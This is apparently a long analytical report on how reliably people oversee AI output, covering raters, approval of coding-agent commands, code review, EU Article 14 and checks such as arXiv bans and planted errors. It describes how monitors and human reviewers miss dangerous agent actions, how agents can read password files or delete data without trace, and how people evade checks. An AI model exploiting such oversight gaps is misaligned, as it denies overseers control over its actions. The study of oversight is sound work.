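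Having little to lose would explain why people don't check in a wide range of cases. Publishers seldom correct or retract papers with leftover chatbot text, and a reviewer who pastes AI output into a confidential review risks little. The experiment with payments and feedback suggests that people check more when something depends on it. Lawyers are an exception, because they continue to file invented cases even though they face fines and publicity. Perhaps they underestimate the chance of getting caught, or greatly underestimate the chance that a case is fake.

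Reliance on the next person is hard to distinguish from individual carelessness. The battery paper is famous because its opening sentence got past five authors, an editor, reviewers and a typesetter, so it is weak evidence that each of them counted on the others. Suppose nine people handle each paper, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing a chatbot's greeting. All nine will miss it in about one paper in 500. If 10,000 manuscripts started with such a greeting, about 20 would reach print even if nobody relied on anyone else.

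Better evidence comes from people who have described what they assumed. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief relying on research by his colleague Schwartz, and the *Sun-Times*' owner admitted assuming that King Features had an editorial process. Both had reasons for not checking that were unrelated to AI's reliability. LoDuca did not know that a chatbot had been involved, so if he was complacent, it was about Schwartz's research.

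Complacency fits best when the same person reviews AI output day after day and most of it is good. That describes the hospital staff in Timișoara, and perhaps the reviewers at Sullivan & Cromwell, if they had grown used to clean drafts. The diagnosis would be stronger if researchers had records of how closely these people checked at first, how closely they check now, and how often the drafts were wrong. With only the finished documents, an investigator can't tell whether a reviewer's attention slipped or the reviewer never intended to read the draft.

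## What happens to oversight that counts on a human reader?

People who oversee an AI system will probably miss most of its bad outputs if the outputs come quickly and nearly all of them are harmless. In the best experiment on this, paid testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands from an AI programming tool. The evidence on other kinds of oversight is weaker. Many raters and programmers seem to rush or skip some of the reading, but the studies don't measure how many bad outputs they miss.

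### Reading, noticing and acting

To stop a bad output, a person has to read it, notice the fault and do something about it. Each step has its own probability:

- *r* is the chance that the person reads the output.
- *d* is the chance that a person who reads it detects the fault.
- *a* is the chance that a person who has detected the fault acts on it.

The chance of stopping a bad output is then *r* × *d* × *a*. As a made-up example, suppose an overseer reads half of the outputs, detects 60% of the faults in them and acts on 90% of those. The overseer stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of the bad outputs.

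A second reader who is equally careful and works independently also has a 27% chance of stopping each bad output. Both readers miss 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% of the bad outputs, so together they stop 47%. But the second reader may relax because somebody has already checked. If the second reader reads half as often, that person stops only 13.5%, and the pair stops 1 − 0.73 × 0.865 = 37%. If the first reader also reads half as often because a second check is coming, the pair stops 25%, less than the 27% that the first reader stopped alone.

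However much of an AI's output a person reads, they won't catch its errors if they have no chance of noticing them. Peter LoDuca read the brief in *Mata v. Avianca* before signing it, but he was checking for flow and grammar, so he had almost no chance of noticing an invented case. A reader like this can even do harm, because others see the signature and check less themselves.

Readers with the same gaps in their knowledge add less than the calculation for independent readers suggests. Suppose 60% of faults are obvious to anyone who reads the output and the other 40% are invisible to everyone. Two readers who each read a random 45% of the outputs would then stop 42% of the bad ones, rather than the 47% that calculation gives, and adding more readers could never raise the share above 60%.

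### People who rate answers for training

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater compares two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The rater is supposed to read both answers in full and may also have to check facts.

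Researchers have worried since 2023 about whether such workers do the work themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and estimated that 33% to 46% were produced with an LLM. The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of workers on Prolific, a similar platform aimed at researchers, used an LLM. In a second experiment, the estimate was 27.6% for workers without restrictions and 15.9% for those who were asked directly not to use an LLM and saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy.

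More recent figures vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys in the summer of 2025 and used signs such as pasted text to identify likely LLM use. They found it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a group of 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI, they found no LLM use.

All these people were writing summaries or survey answers. Rating is different because the worker may only have to click on one of two answers, so a chatbot saves more reading than writing. The direct evidence of raters using chatbots is anecdotal and doesn't show how common it is. Futurism reports that a spokeswoman for Mercor, which supplies contractors for AI training, said some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs. According to internal documents described by Futurism, contractors working through the company Scale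 AI on an earlier project to train Google's AI systems submitted "GPT-generated thought processes".

Raters may also lack the time to read properly. In a survey by the US union CWA, more than half of the data workers who received an estimated time for each task felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work. The union has an interest in showing poor working conditions, but the complaint is plausible. A rater who runs out of time can still click on an answer.

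Some projects let raters use LLMs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a set of reward models, reports that annotators could consult search engines and leading LLMs. It adds that the annotator "still reads the response in general". This describes the intended procedure but doesn't show how closely annotators followed it.

Ratings made without reading the answers do limited damage if they are random. Suppose careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, but 30% of all choices are coin flips. The better answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the time, and with enough ratings the developers can still tell which is better. Hurried raters do more damage if they share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, because collecting more ratings doesn't correct the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may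 make raters err in the same direction, so that a thousand ratings contain less information than a thousand independent ones would. If raters let an LLM choose, the developers are collecting that LLM's preferences.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters may still have read the answers, since Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked.

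### Users who approve an agent's actions

An AI agent is an LLM that can also act, for example by running commands or editing files. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission by default before doing either. Each request is short, often a single command, but users face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

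Users approve 97% of the permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every word and makes no mistakes will still approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they must be reading at least some of them. But a plan gives users much more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't prove that users approve commands without reading them.

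An experiment provides much better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

In the model, 13.6% is the product *r* × *d* × *a*, so we can't tell from it how many testers read the command. The change over a session is better evidence of how much they read. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They are unlikely to have lost the ability to recognise a dangerous command within one session, so they were probably reading less. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

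The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own, so programmers working on their own projects would probably take more care. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want these figures to look bad, since it published them to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

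Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. In those sessions, people no longer review most actions.

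### Programmers who review AI-written code

A programmer who reviews AI-written code has to read every changed line and understand how the changes affect the rest of the program. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Giving these developers more time would solve only part of the problem, because the first difficulty concerns how much they read (*r*) and the second concerns whether they detect problems when they do (*d*).

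The survey may include some careless answers. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, mostly because people had finished too quickly. One discarded response contained leftover chatbot text that began "A strong survey response would be".

Developers who read code carefully do not necessarily read permission requests carefully. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference could be chance. Reviewing the code doesn't reveal everything an agent did, because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code it submits.

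Public records on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software, also show how often people comment on AI-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. Overall, about 16% of the pull requests had a recorded human reviewer.

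People may still have read some of the other 84%. A project's maintainer can read a change and accept it without comment, and the person who set the agent to work may have read the code before submitting it. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the records show a human reviewer about as often for the agents' pull requests (30%) as for the people's (31%).

The larger difference is that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests in those projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who gives such an instruction has noticed something, but may have seen only a failed test without reading the code.

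People seem to engage with AI-written code when they discuss it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), the analysis covered 278,790 review conversations. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are more careful with AI-written code or that it has more problems. The figure excludes code that nobody discussed.

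Unlike text, code can be run through automated tests that find some faults without a reader. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers relied on such tests when reviewing agents' code. But tests find only the faults they cover, so somebody still has to read the code to find the rest.

### Oversight that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in recruitment or credit scoring and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Ordinary uses such as drafting a consulting report or a product listing are generally not high-risk.

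Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

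Article 14 doesn't specify how many outputs a person must read or how closely. Oversight measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the circumstances, so an overseer might read every recommendation about a job applicant or only monitor a system's overall performance. An overseer who reads each recommendation may also have to read the application, since they may not be able to spot the system's mistakes from the recommendation alone.

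Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

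There is no evidence yet of how people behave under Article 14, but there is reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias will be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of those, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the developers who reported no such knowledge. Knowing about incidents evidently didn't make most of them read closely, though it probably didn't make anyone careless either. People who approve freely may run into more incidents.

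Legal researchers have raised related objections. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides whether an overseer has 20 cases a day or 200. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

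Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Two people who check independently stop far more errors than two who rely on each other. But the requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

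### Green's argument that oversight can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do more than fail. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Policymakers worry that an algorithm will make harmful mistakes, and allow governments to use it on the condition that a person oversees it.
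2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, so many of the harmful mistakes remain.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes the algorithm look acceptable, so governments adopt systems that they should have rejected.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the overseer.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight, and get approval through a democratic process.

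Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also thinks too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about AI once someone is watching it.

The second step of Green's argument has good support from the experiments on automation bias. Green also points out in Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The third step is harder to establish because it depends on what governments would have done without the oversight rule. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 harmful mistakes a year and the overseer stops 27 of them. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the rule prevents 27 mistakes. If the agency adopted the algorithm only because the rule made it acceptable, the rule has led to 73 mistakes, minus those that officials would have made without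 the algorithm. A survey of policies can't show which case is more common.

A defender of oversight rules could therefore accept that overseers are unreliable and still prefer them to nothing. That is reasonable when a system will be used regardless, as AI programming tools already are. But unreliable oversight is a poor reason to approve a system that would be too dangerous without it, unless someone has measured how much the overseer catches.

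### Giving people less to read

Another response to Green is that people oversee badly because they have too much to read, so they should read less and read it properly. An organisation can have them read only a random sample of outputs, those with the most at stake, or those an AI system has flagged.

Somebody who can't carefully read 10,000 outputs may be able to read a random sample of 100. The sample gives an estimate of how often the system fails, which may be enough to decide whether to fix it. But the other 99% of the outputs go out unread, including most of the bad ones. That may be acceptable for product descriptions, but not for commands that could delete a company's data.

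Small samples also tend to miss rare faults. If one output in 200 is bad, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of containing at least one bad output. If the reader detects only 60% of faults, the chance of finding one falls to 26%. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the reader would have to read about 1,000 outputs. Sampling therefore still relies on a person who reads every item in the sample closely and knows enough to recognise a fault.

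People might also work more carefully if they know someone will check a sample of their work. In 2023, the instructions for the summaries on Mechanical Turk warned that the researchers would "manually inspect some of them", yet a third or more of the summaries probably came from an LLM. There was no comparison group without the warning, so it may still have had some effect. The workers may also have expected an LLM's summary to pass inspection. In the follow-up on Prolific, the summaries that seemed to come from an LLM kept more of the abstract's essential keywords than the others (40% against 31%).

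Many programmers are content to read only the most important AI output. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who lets Claude Code run without approving each action, but personally reviews what it writes when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

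This approach requires somebody to know in advance which outputs matter. Deloitte's staff used AI to format citations, which probably seemed too trivial to check carefully. The approach also depends on people reading more closely when more is at stake, and they don't always. Of the developers surveyed, 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. For most types of action, the 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm gave approval without close review more often than the others did.

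AI systems that flag suspicious outputs have the strongest results so far. Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands that its human testers had seen, and it blocked 89% of them. The published totals also allow a comparison of which commands each side caught:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

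The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of the ones it missed. If a person had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed as well as these testers did, the total share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The numbers are small, but the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so a human reader would help least where the automatic check fails.

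When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The user still has to judge some flagged actions, and many of these will be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a system flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the safe ones. (These figures are made up, apart from the 89%.) Of 100,000 actions, it would flag 89 dangerous and 999 safe ones, so about one flag in 12 would be justified. That gives the user far more reason to pay attention than one danger in 1,000 requests, but with so many false alarms, the user may still learn to dismiss the flags.

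A flagging system needs a reader who takes its warnings seriously, can tell which are right, and doesn't treat the lack of a warning as proof that an output is safe. The organisation relies on the system alone for unflagged outputs. That can be the safer choice, as it seems to be for Claude Code's permission requests, but the organisation shouldn't call it human oversight.

### How far the evidence carries over

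Most of the people in the cases of leftover chatbot text and invented references were authors, lawyers and freelancers, not trained overseers. They had used AI to finish their own work faster and wanted the result to be good enough. An overseer whose whole job is to check a system, and who has enough time to do it, may well read more, so these cases don't show how such a person would typically behave.

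In other respects, overseers have a harder task. An author has several months to read one paper, while a user of a coding agent may get a hundred approval requests in an afternoon. Faults are also rarer in these requests, and people tend to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. A lawyer who gets ten citations from a chatbot has a fair chance of receiving a fake, but someone approving routine commands might not see a dangerous one for weeks.

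The faults also differ in how easy they are to notice. A chatbot's greeting in a journal article is obvious to anyone who reads it, so *d* is close to one, while a subtle error in a program may get past someone who has read every line. Leftover text is therefore good evidence that *r* can be very low even when several people are assigned to read, but it doesn't show how well a person would detect the subtler faults that oversight of AI systems has to catch. Invented references are a closer comparison because someone has to look them up to find the fault. Most of those in the preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed remained in the published journal versions.

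Anthropic's experiment is the closest match, since its testers were overseeing an agent and the fault was rare. But the dangerous command was short and clear. A faulty change spread over several files takes longer to read and is harder to recognise, so reviewers as inattentive as the testers may do worse than 13.6%. Reviewers who know the program and will have to repair any damage may do considerably better.

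## Can an institution tell whether someone read, and make them do it?

An institution can sometimes prove that someone didn't read or check a text, but it has no direct way to see that someone did. With many of its methods, it punishes people for leaving visible traces, such as a chatbot's closing comment, and removing a trace usually takes less work than checking the text. Planted errors are harder to get past without reading, but they work better for testing people who review many documents than for testing authors who write a few.

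### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint archive arXiv, announced on X a new penalty. According to 404 Media, it applies to submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check an LLM's output. arXiv bans those authors for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their papers before arXiv will host them.

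Dietterich's examples were invented references and leftover comments from the LLM. One comment is an offer to change a "200 word summary". Another is a note that the data in a table are only illustrative, with an instruction to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". Both kinds of evidence fit the rule because it is about checking, not reading. But an invented reference doesn't by itself prove that an LLM was involved.

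Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, but thinks researchers should treat it as real. Dietterich also described the penalty to *Nature*. He said arXiv had already punished violations of its code of conduct, but had only recently standardised the penalties for misusing AI and was publicising them as a deterrent. arXiv's policy already made each author fully responsible for a paper's contents, including anything an AI tool had written.

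A blogger at Economist Writing Every Day objected that requiring peer review first amounts to a lifetime ban on using arXiv for preprints. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder rule. *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, 2026) quotes him as saying that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and that arXiv will require peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases". The restriction typically ends after three such papers.

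arXiv usually holds all the authors of a paper jointly responsible. This gives each of them a reason to check what the others wrote, which could help when everyone assumes that somebody else has done it. There are exceptions for people whose names were added without their knowledge, and for collaborations with thousands of members. In those, arXiv expects the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance.

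### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that this will be enough. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Richardson argues that arXiv would have to judge each case and answer appeals, when thousands of manuscripts with invented references may appear there every year. If it pursues only a few, authors have little reason to change.

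The workload could be large. Suppose there are 10,000 such manuscripts a year and each takes two hours, appeals included (both figures are made up). That comes to 20,000 hours, or about 11 people working full time. arXiv's moderators are volunteers who already struggle to keep up with submissions.

But arXiv may not have to catch everyone. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told *Nature* of "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. In October, when arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, Dietterich similarly said that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time (Gault, 2026, *arXiv Is Rate Limiting Submissions Because It Can’t Keep up With AI Slop*). Banning a few hundred such people could save the moderators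 a lot of work.

Invented references are a different problem because, as Zhao and colleagues found, they are spread thinly over many papers. Many of these papers' authors probably submit too rarely to ever reach the monthly limit, so the ban can only work on them as a threat.

Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms," she told *Times Higher Education*. Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objected in *Nature* that banned researchers will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to host their work, and that platforms need to act together.

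arXiv does not appear to have published the number of authors it has suspended. Submissions have kept growing, from just over 30,000 in March to 40,363 in September. The total for October, the first month of the new limit, was a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals don't show whether the ban has failed, because authors could be checking their papers more carefully while writing more of them. To find out, someone would have to repeat the audit by Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in August 2025, and allow for the fact that newer models may invent fewer references.

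### Wikipedia's deletion rules

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a week of discussion. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators skip the discussion for "LLM-generated pages without human review", as WikiProject AI Cleanup describes them.

Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes the two kinds of evidence that qualify a page for deletion. One is leftover chatbot text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is a citation to a nonexistent paper or an unrelated source, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science. The editors who wrote the rule took the leftover text as a sign that the submitter had not even proofread the page, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*.

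Wikipedia relies on much the same evidence as arXiv, but it penalizes the page rather than the person. Deleting a good page by mistake does limited harm, because somebody can restore or rewrite it, whereas a mistaken ban could set a researcher back a year. Wikipedia can therefore act on weaker evidence. Its rule is designed mainly for speed. One supporter said in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that people could generate "a lot of bogus content" and that editors needed to be able to delete it just as quickly.

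Quick deletion matters because checking articles properly is slow. Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose programmes add articles to Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178 (6%). *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that about half of the organisation's staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged text.

Since March 2026, Wikipedia has largely prohibited using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, and it now lets editors remove some suspected AI text without reading it. The guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows this when a person has a history of AI use and their contributions match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. The editor who removes the text must link to a discussion that justifies the removal. Anyone may restore the text, but must first review all of it closely, including its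 sources, and take responsibility for it.

This guideline requires the person who wants to keep a passage to read it, whereas normally an editor who wants to remove one has to read it and find something wrong. Editors can remove text even if it has no telltale phrases, because removal depends on the contributor's record. But someone who disguises AI text well from the start may never get a record that would justify removal. Wikipedia also can't see whether someone who restores a passage has read it, so it can only penalise people who repeatedly restore bad text.

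### Why it pays to hide the traces

Glynn warns that some authors will disguise AI text instead of checking it. Disguise would "mask the symptoms" and leave the errors in place. The warning applies to any penalty triggered by visible traces of AI.

The argument can be put as a comparison of costs:

- *s* is the time it takes to remove the visible traces.
- *v* is the time it takes to check the text properly.
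- *q* is the chance that the institution still catches an author who has only removed the traces.
- *F* is the loss from the penalty, measured in hours.

Removing the traces costs the author *s* + *q* × *F* on average, and checking costs *v*. If a proper check makes a penalty impossible, an author who cares only about these costs will check when

*q* × *F* > *v* − *s*

As a made-up example, suppose it takes five minutes to delete the chatbot's phrases and two hours to look up 40 references, and a ban is as bad for the author as losing 100 hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if *q* is above about 1.9%. If the institution can detect only the phrases, *q* is zero, and no penalty is large enough to make the author check.

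The same calculation is a partial answer to Richardson. If arXiv caught just one in 20 manuscripts with unchecked references and banned their authors, *q* would be 5% and the expected loss would be five hours, well above the time checking takes. A severe penalty can deter people even when it is enforced selectively, but only if they know about it and believe it could happen to them.

A penalty for invented references gives authors a reason to do at least part of the checking, because they have to find out which references are invented to remove them, whereas they can delete a chatbot's greeting without learning anything about the rest of the text. The penalty still doesn't give them a reason to read the sources, and some people delete only the evidence, as the lawyers in the Oregon case did with their fake citations.

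Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary quoted by Retraction Watch, they argue that this might lead authors to check their references more closely. That is plausible, but for it to work, publishers would have to retract such papers far more often than they have retracted papers with leftover chatbot text.

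Publishers also vary widely in how they treat invented references in submissions. According to Naddaf and Quill, Springer Nature withdraws such a submission, and Alison Johnston bars its authors from resubmitting the work to the journal she co-edits. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, but may also ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. An author who expects to be asked for a revision has little reason to check the references beforehand, because the publisher will find the bad ones.

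arXiv already sees people adapting. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that its detection tools have a "short useful lifetime", because AI tools evolve and "users react to arXiv measures". Testing a new tool and putting it into service takes a lot of work, and by then people may have found a way around it.

Glynn still wants journals to enforce their rules when they detect violations, because ignoring them suggests to authors that they needn't declare AI use. Glynn compares declaring AI use to declaring conflicts of interest, which researchers now do routinely because the consequences of hiding them are severe. Enforcement could make more authors admit to using AI, and readers could then be more careful with the text. But an author can truthfully declare a chatbot's help without having read what it wrote.

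### Software that looks up references

Reference checkers work on the text itself, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careless or dishonest. According to Tay, they generally take an identifier from the reference, look up its record in a public database, and compare the title, first author, year and journal. Without an identifier, they have to rely on the title, which makes mistakes more likely.

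The software greatly reduces the time people need to check citations. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. At three minutes each, checking the flagged citations would take 450 hours, compared with 35,000 hours for all of them. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. The organisers rejected those confirmed to contain invented citations but would not say how many they rejected.

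A person still has to check the references that a program flags. Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for researchers, through a checker, which matched 93 and marked seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or an altered title. The test was small and included no invented references, so it can't show how many of those the checker would miss. But the seven false alarms are a good reason not to let such a program issue bans by itself.

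The two search tools invented nothing in this test, which Tay attributes to how such tools are built:

1. The system searches a database and gives each paper it finds a label.
2. An LLM writes an answer that cites the labels.
3. An ordinary program compares every label in the answer with the list of papers found.
4. If a label isn't on the list, the LLM has to write the answer again. Otherwise, the program adds the full references.

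An author who uses such a tool can submit a flawless reference list without opening any of the papers. The LLM may still have misread a paper or cited it for something the paper didn't study. Tay mentions SemanticCite, a tool that tries to find such errors by checking whether the full text of each source supports the claim it is cited for.

Invented references have been a sign to editors that authors didn't check their work. Dietterich asked in *Nature* what else authors might be failing to check if they miss "these simple things". As software removes more invented references, editors will lose that sign, even if authors check everything else as little as before. If a journal only wants fewer false references, though, it may not care who or what removes them.

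### Lawyers who certify that they checked

Some courts require lawyers to certify that they have verified their citations. Signing the certificate takes almost no effort and is no proof that they did. It is mainly useful because a lawyer who has signed a specific statement about AI and citations can't easily claim later not to have known about the risk.

Rule 11 already requires a general certification in US federal courts, but that did not stop Peter LoDuca from signing the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*. A more specific certificate might have prompted him to ask Steven Schwartz where the cases came from, or he might have signed that without asking too.

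There is no good evidence that certification or sanctions have reduced the number of invented cases. Damien Charlotin's yearly count of US cases involving lawyers kept rising while sanctions became widely known. His worldwide count has fallen recently, which he attributes mainly to better AI. A fairer test would compare the number of invented cases per thousand filings in similar courts with and without a certification rule.

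A court could instead ask for something that is hard to produce without checking, such as printed copies of the cited cases, which Judge Henry Wingate now requires from his staff. The copies have to come from a court or a legal database, because ChatGPT made up most of the decisions attached to LoDuca's affidavit, and even then someone could print a case without reading it.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

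Airport security tests whether screeners are paying attention by adding false images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners report them. Axon, which makes police body cameras, offers a similar option in Draft One, its program for drafting police reports. Departments can choose to have the program plant errors in the drafts to see whether officers correct them.

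The experiments with Claude Code's permission requests and with doctors' replies to patients used the same method, and both found that people missed a lot of errors. An organisation could use this method on its own staff.

A supervisor can learn little about one person from a single planted error. Suppose a careful officer reads every draft, a careless one reads half of them, and both catch 90% of the planted errors in the drafts they read. The careful officer will miss a single planted error 10% of the time, and the careless one will catch it 45% of the time. If the supervisor plants ten errors and requires officers to catch at least seven, the careful officer will fail about 1% of the time, and the careless one will pass about 10% of the time.

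Planting errors suits people who review AI output every day. It is a poor fit for journals, because an author who writes three papers a year would take years to encounter ten planted errors. Daily reviewers are also the most at risk of automation complacency, which planted errors may reduce as well as measure. If a tool makes one error in 500 drafts and the organisation plants another in every 50, someone who reviews 50 drafts a week has an error to find about once a week instead of once every ten weeks. If the software reports each miss immediately, reviewers also get the feedback that made people rely less on a bad chatbot in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

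Planted errors have to resemble real ones. An absurd sentence in a police report tests whether the officer read the draft, but not whether the officer would notice that it had confused two witnesses. The software also has to stop any planted error the reviewer misses, because a false detail left in a police report could end up in court.

### The cheapest way past each check

The methods differ most in what a person who doesn't want to read has to do to get past them.

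| Method | Cheapest way past it | Does that require reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leftover phrases | Search for the phrases and delete them | Hardly |
| Penalty for invented references | Run a reference checker and replace what it flags | No |
| Certificate that citations were verified | Sign it | No |
| Copies of every cited case | Download them from a legal database | No, but the cases have to exist |
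| Hidden phrase in a document | Remove the instruction, or reword the LLM's answer | A little |
| Planted errors | Find and correct them | Yes, unless another AI tool can find them |

Planted errors work best because the reviewer doesn't know where they are, so looking for them is much the same as looking for real ones. The last row gives a serious exception, which is that a reviewer could pass the test without reading by asking a second LLM to find the mistakes. If that LLM also catches the real mistakes, the organisation loses little except its knowledge of who is doing the work. But the test results will be misleadingly good if it catches only the planted ones.

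A teacher can similarly add a hidden instruction to an essay question, telling an LLM to mention something absurd. If the LLM does so, a student who leaves the absurd detail in has probably not read the essay. But this doesn't catch a student who reads the essay and deletes the odd sentence, even if the LLM wrote everything else.

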